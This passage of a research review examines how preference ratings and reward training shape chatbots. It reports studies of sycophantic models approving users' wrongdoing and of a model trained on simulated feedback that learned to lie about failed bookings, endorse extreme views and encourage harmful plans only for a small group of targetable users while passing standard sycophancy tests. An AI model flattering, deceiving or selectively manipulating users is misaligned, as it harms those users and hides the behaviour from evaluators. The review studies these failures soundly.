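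The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the study's 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the team instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

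The table gives the estimated difference that approval made, in points on a 7-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

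Participants also trusted the approving version more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. A developer running an A/B test that recorded only quality ratings and return visits would have chosen the approving version, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

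A text's quality rating can also be a poor guide to how much it influences readers. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants rated the same text about 0.64 points lower for quality when they thought it came from an AI system, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much it swayed them.

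The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The table shows the difference between approval and condemnation, so part of the effect may come from the disapproving replies, which could have made people feel guiltier than they would have felt on their own. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral baseline was hard to build because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Without that baseline, the quality ratings show that people prefer endorsement to condemnation, but not whether they prefer it to a tactful answer that takes both sides seriously.

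Another difficulty with the live chats is that the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault. The disapproving version would have misled a participant who had behaved well. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because the forum had reached a verdict. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

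### Training on simulated users

If people give higher ratings to a model that approves of them, training on their feedback could make the model worse for them. Testing this on real users would be costly and, for harmful advice, unethical, so Williams and colleagues used other language models to play the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and collected its highest- and lowest-rated conversations. They then trained it on these with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle.

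The simulated users rewarded the model for claiming that failed bookings had gone through, endorsing extreme political opinions, and encouraging harmful plans they already favoured. The model learned to do all three within a few rounds. It had done little of this before training, though it already tended to agree with users' politics.

In another version, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with such users, too few to change the average much. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored no worse than the original.

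Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training mix. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking.

These results show that such training can go wrong, but not how often it does in real products. The team chose situations where they expected trouble, and they concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Commercial developers also combine user feedback with other reward signals, which might restrain the model. In Wen's experiments, however, training raised real people's approval of wrong answers, in tasks with much lower stakes.

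### Checks that don't depend on approval

Developers can test for sycophancy directly, and some now report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic assessed sycophancy as part of the model's alignment. The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 lists "user wellbeing evaluations" separately from tests of honesty and alignment. Wellbeing evaluations examine how a model responds to sensitive prompts, so an answer can fail even if a user would have liked it.

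The results have not improved with every release. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 performed much like earlier models on user wellbeing. It found that some of Claude Fable 5's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt. In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 about equal to its predecessor, but noted that its answers in some conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than they should be. The extra length and detail could have raised its win rate in a side-by-side comparison.

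The name "user wellbeing" is somewhat misleading, because these tests measure a chatbot's answers, not what happens to users. Someone has to decide in advance how a chatbot should reply to a person in distress, and for tests in a system card, the company selling the model usually makes that decision. To check whether the approved answers help, researchers have to follow people over time. Sharma's team cites two randomised trials of sustained use of AI systems, and neither found clear long-term benefits for psychological and social health.

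A company with millions of users could easily recruit enough people for such a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in wellbeing, it would need survey responses from about 1,570 people in each group. If one in five responded after three months, it would have to invite about 7,850 per group. People who skip the survey might differ from those who complete it, particularly if one version of the chatbot had driven more users away. Frequent model updates are a larger obstacle. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the sycophancy episode, or one every two to three months, so a three-month trial of one version would often end after the next had replaced it.

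## Whose preferences are measured, and whether preferences are values

Every win rate and reward score averages over people who want different things from a chatbot, so the results depend on whom the researchers ask and how they combine the choices. The same would be true of a trial that followed users for three months.

### Who gave the ratings

Much of the early preference data came from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 115 annotators produced Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which many of the experiments described above used.

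Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They matched 300 participants in the UK and 300 in the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and found the rest through 33 studies in other countries. All were English-speaking online workers, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

Participants filled in a survey, then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. They saw up to four models' answers to their first message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because it wanted to record differences of opinion.

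In the survey, nearly everyone thought that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Respondents were split on whether a model should reflect the user's own values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

Kirk's team ranked 21 models by how often participants preferred their answers to those of other models. In random samples of 100 participants, almost any of the top ten could come first. Rankings also varied with the topic and where participants lived. PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Only about 900 participants came from outside the two census-matched samples, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

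The team then simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Each panel picked the model it rated highest, and the team calculated how the wider population had rated that model. Larger panels tended to choose better. In the US, panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for people who were not white. No model satisfied a majority, and the most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four answers, compared with 25% for a random pick.

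### Which answers people could choose from

Recruiting a wider range of people achieves little if the answers they choose between all express the same values. Zhang's team, most of them at Meta, worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, two expressing opposite values and one balanced, and the fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

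The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. For example, a traditional reply to a grieving person might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might mention that healing takes time.

In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other on both scales. The 21 language models varied much less. When they answered the same prompts freely in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and autonomous side, compared with only 41% of people's scores. That figure is approximate because GPT-4o, which placed the models' answers on the scales, was right on 80% to 91% of the prepared answers, and because the main analysis excluded every case in which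 someone chose the default Llama answer.

The preference pairs used in training can record only a choice between the answers on offer. When researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that stressed security. When they asked a model to write four answers expressing diverse values in a single reply, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

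In the next experiment, a judge labelled answers to PRISM's prompts according to one chosen value at a time, and models were trained on the labels. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the original on the chosen value only about half the time, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows that models can learn such a preference from training, but not that people who hold these values would like the resulting model.

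Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, with paid annotators in the same five countries.

| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts in the Community Alignment dataset, so researchers can see whether annotators disagreed about the same answers. Most datasets have only one annotator per prompt, which makes this comparison impossible.

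### When experts disagree

Experts disagree too. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists each score 360 replies to invented mental-health messages from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. Although the psychiatrists had first practised using the scales together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from noise. The share from differences between replies was 9% for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply sets out the limits of an AI system.

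The researchers report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their scores differed from the average by 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, and by the same amount for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

The scores for boundaries are the best evidence that some of the disagreement was a matter of principle. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that only replies reminding users they were talking to an AI system, not a professional, deserved a high score. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist scored 4, the first scored 163 as 2, a pattern too regular to come from careless mistakes. Averaging the two scores gives those 163 replies a 3, which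 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

The study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was also principled. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so a settled view can look the same as a passing impression. The measure of agreement also counts two raters as disagreeing when one is stricter on every reply, even if they rank the replies in the same order. Side-by-side comparisons would remove the disagreement caused by strictness. The harm scores are hard to interpret because the description of the scales makes 5 the best score, while the results treat a high score as more harm.

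It would help to split the question about boundaries into whether a reply reveals that it comes from an AI system and whether it should. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on the first, but they would still disagree on the second, which the developer has to decide. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, keeping ratings from different approaches separate, and having a person review the most disputed cases.

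### How a reward model combines different preferences

Standard reward training pools everyone's choices and learns one score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against all the others.

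Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, yet B gets the highest reward. This happens because, when the training loss is at its minimum, an answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. For A, the predictions are 37% against B and 73% against C, which total 110%, as do the two actual rates of 55%. An answer with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their average actual win rates. B has the highest average, so the reward model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, although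 only 45% do.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head. But B may be the better choice here, since no raters rank it last and 45% rank A last.

A stronger objection is that C affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 55% to 45%. The theorem also assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. If they compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as either one with C, A would get the highest score. A developer who decides which answers to compare, and how often, therefore influences which one wins.

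Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If two-thirds of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.54 and A would come first.

Real training is more complicated than a vote on three options because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, and the policy may change while people are still providing data.

### When a minority cares more

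Borda count also leaves out how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Some low-income students need to know about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid, but most users have higher incomes and would prefer to read about something else.

Suppose the information is worth 20 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and costs everyone else 1 point. Including it would raise the average benefit by

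0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points.

Yet 80% of users would choose the answer without it, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

More comparisons would not fix this. If the information were worth only 2 points to low-income users, everyone would make the same choices and the data would be identical, but including the information would lower the average benefit by 0.4 points, so the best answer would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons alone. They also found that reward training gets the order right if, roughly, people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to another and follow the same distribution for each. That condition fails when one answer matters far more to one group.

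Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit can be lost when people's choices are partly random. They assume that people who care more choose more consistently, so the data contain some information about how much people care. A parameter β, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, sets how closely choices follow benefits. "Distortion" is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the trained policy's average benefit.

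For large β, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is about β/2. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, achieves this. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no upper bound, depending on which pairs people compare. If β is 10, the best method would deliver about a fifth of the achievable average benefit in the worst case, and RLHF would deliver about a tenth or less. These are theoretical worst cases, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

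A reward model can at least indicate where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the models which criterion each comparison reflected. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower figure for the mixed data correctly signalled that the model lacked relevant information, in this case the criterion behind each comparison.

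The team then used these ranges to make the reward model more cautious about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A cautious version, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so on 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. This would not help in the Pell Grant example, where the lowest value of including the information is −1 and the lowest value of leaving it out is 0, so a cautious model would also leave it out.

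### Serving each person separately

Developers could avoid combining people's preferences by predicting what each user wants. *PRISM-X* (2026) studies this kind of personalised fine-tuning using the PRISM dataset, because few others link people's ratings to detailed profiles. PRISM's participants also described in their own words how they wanted an AI system to behave.

*Personalized RewardBench*, published in April 2026, tests whether reward models can recognise a good answer for a particular person. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that would satisfy the person who asked. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5.

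| | Answers that covered the points | Answers that avoided them |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the person's list | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest accuracy in any subject area, 75.9%. The paper presents this as evidence that reward models struggle with personal preferences. But in the main test, the general reward models received no information about the user, so they could only have beaten chance by finding signs of quality that most people would recognise. The lower three rows of the table suggest that such signs existed, so the benchmark measures general quality as well as personal fit. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers.

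Even an accurate prediction of someone's taste may not be a good guide to how a chatbot should treat them. Suppose someone slightly prefers news summaries that blame one political party. A model personalised to their ratings provides more of these summaries, so they see fewer facts that might change their mind. Their next ratings may then show a stronger preference, which the model helped to create. PRISM can't test for this, because participants spent only about 70 minutes on the whole task.

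Personalisation can also help people who don't share the majority's views. Someone who wants religious comfort after a death may not get it from a model that averages their wishes with everyone else's. The risk of entrenchment is probably lower when people give written instructions, which they can read and revise, than when a model infers their tastes from ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained models, each towards a single set of values, only as an experiment and do not recommend releasing them.

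### From preferences to values

Anyone who treats a higher reward or win rate as evidence that a model serves human values better is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. People's choices between answers reveal their preferences.
2. Those preferences are stable, and comparable between people.
3. Satisfying them is good for the people who have them.
4. Adding them up is a fair way to decide for everyone.

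A person's choice between two answers clearly expresses an opinion when one addresses the question and the other ignores it, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that other choices may express no opinion at all. People's choices may also differ from their stated priorities. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design may partly explain this, but someone can also sincerely value accuracy and still pick the friendlier reply.

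Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of the meaning of values. Two people might choose the same reply to a grieving friend, one because it is kind and the other because it is honest. A reward model records the same preference for both, even though their values would lead them to choose differently if the next reply were kind but untrue.

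The evidence on whether people's ratings are stable is mixed. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for cases where one person had rated almost identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases, so most were fairly stable.

Preferences are hard to compare between people. Preference pairs avoid the need for a shared rating scale, but if every comparison counts equally, someone who makes 600 has 100 times the influence of someone who makes 6, regardless of how much each person cares.

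Even one person's values may not fit on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured in a common unit. In a standard philosophical test for this, suppose you can't choose between a frank review of your novel and a gentle one. If the two were equal in value, correcting a typing error in the frank review should make you prefer it. If you still can't choose, they were not equal, and neither was better. A reward model can't represent this, because if two scores aren't equal, one is higher.

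Satisfying a preference can also be bad for the person who has it. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may be short-sighted or lack information, and give the example of those who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence that they can cause harm. Claude's users also gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Satisfying other preferences harms someone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't address which ones are acceptable. A man who consistently prefers answers that help him humiliate a colleague can still be rational under this theory.

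Counting each comparison equally is a moral choice, and in the Pell Grant example it harms the people who most need help. A developer could give more weight to those with the most at stake, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Such weighting would also give people a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an AI system by standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors this way. A good doctor listens to what patients want but does not prescribe antibiotics for a cold even if they ask. But people disagree about roles too. The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries was largely about what role an AI system should have. Any negotiation would also need a way to find out what the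 participants want, so the proposal still depends on preferences.

The best defence of using preferences is that informed preferences matter, rather than raw choices. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's "manifest" preferences from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Suppose someone asks about a changing mole and prefers the reply that calls it harmless. If they knew it might be cancer, they would prefer the reply that advised seeing a doctor. On this view, their first choice was a mistake about what would serve their aims, so a model that followed it would not give them what they really wanted.

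Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, but researchers can approximate them by giving raters facts, time and the chance to reconsider. Someone still has to decide which facts matter and when a rater has reflected enough. More information also doesn't guarantee agreement. The three psychiatrists were experts with shared instructions, and they still applied different standards.

Defenders can also ask what would replace preferences. If a company's staff or a panel of experts decides what is good for users, their own values replace the users' values, and users have less chance to object. Surveys of wellbeing also depend on people's judgements, and on which questions researchers choose to ask. Asking people what they prefer at least gives them a say, and other researchers can repeat the exercise with different people. This defence works best for matters of taste, such as the tone of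 a wedding speech, where there is little to judge by except what the couple and their guests like. It is weaker in the mole example, because a doctor can examine the mole without asking which reply the patient preferred.
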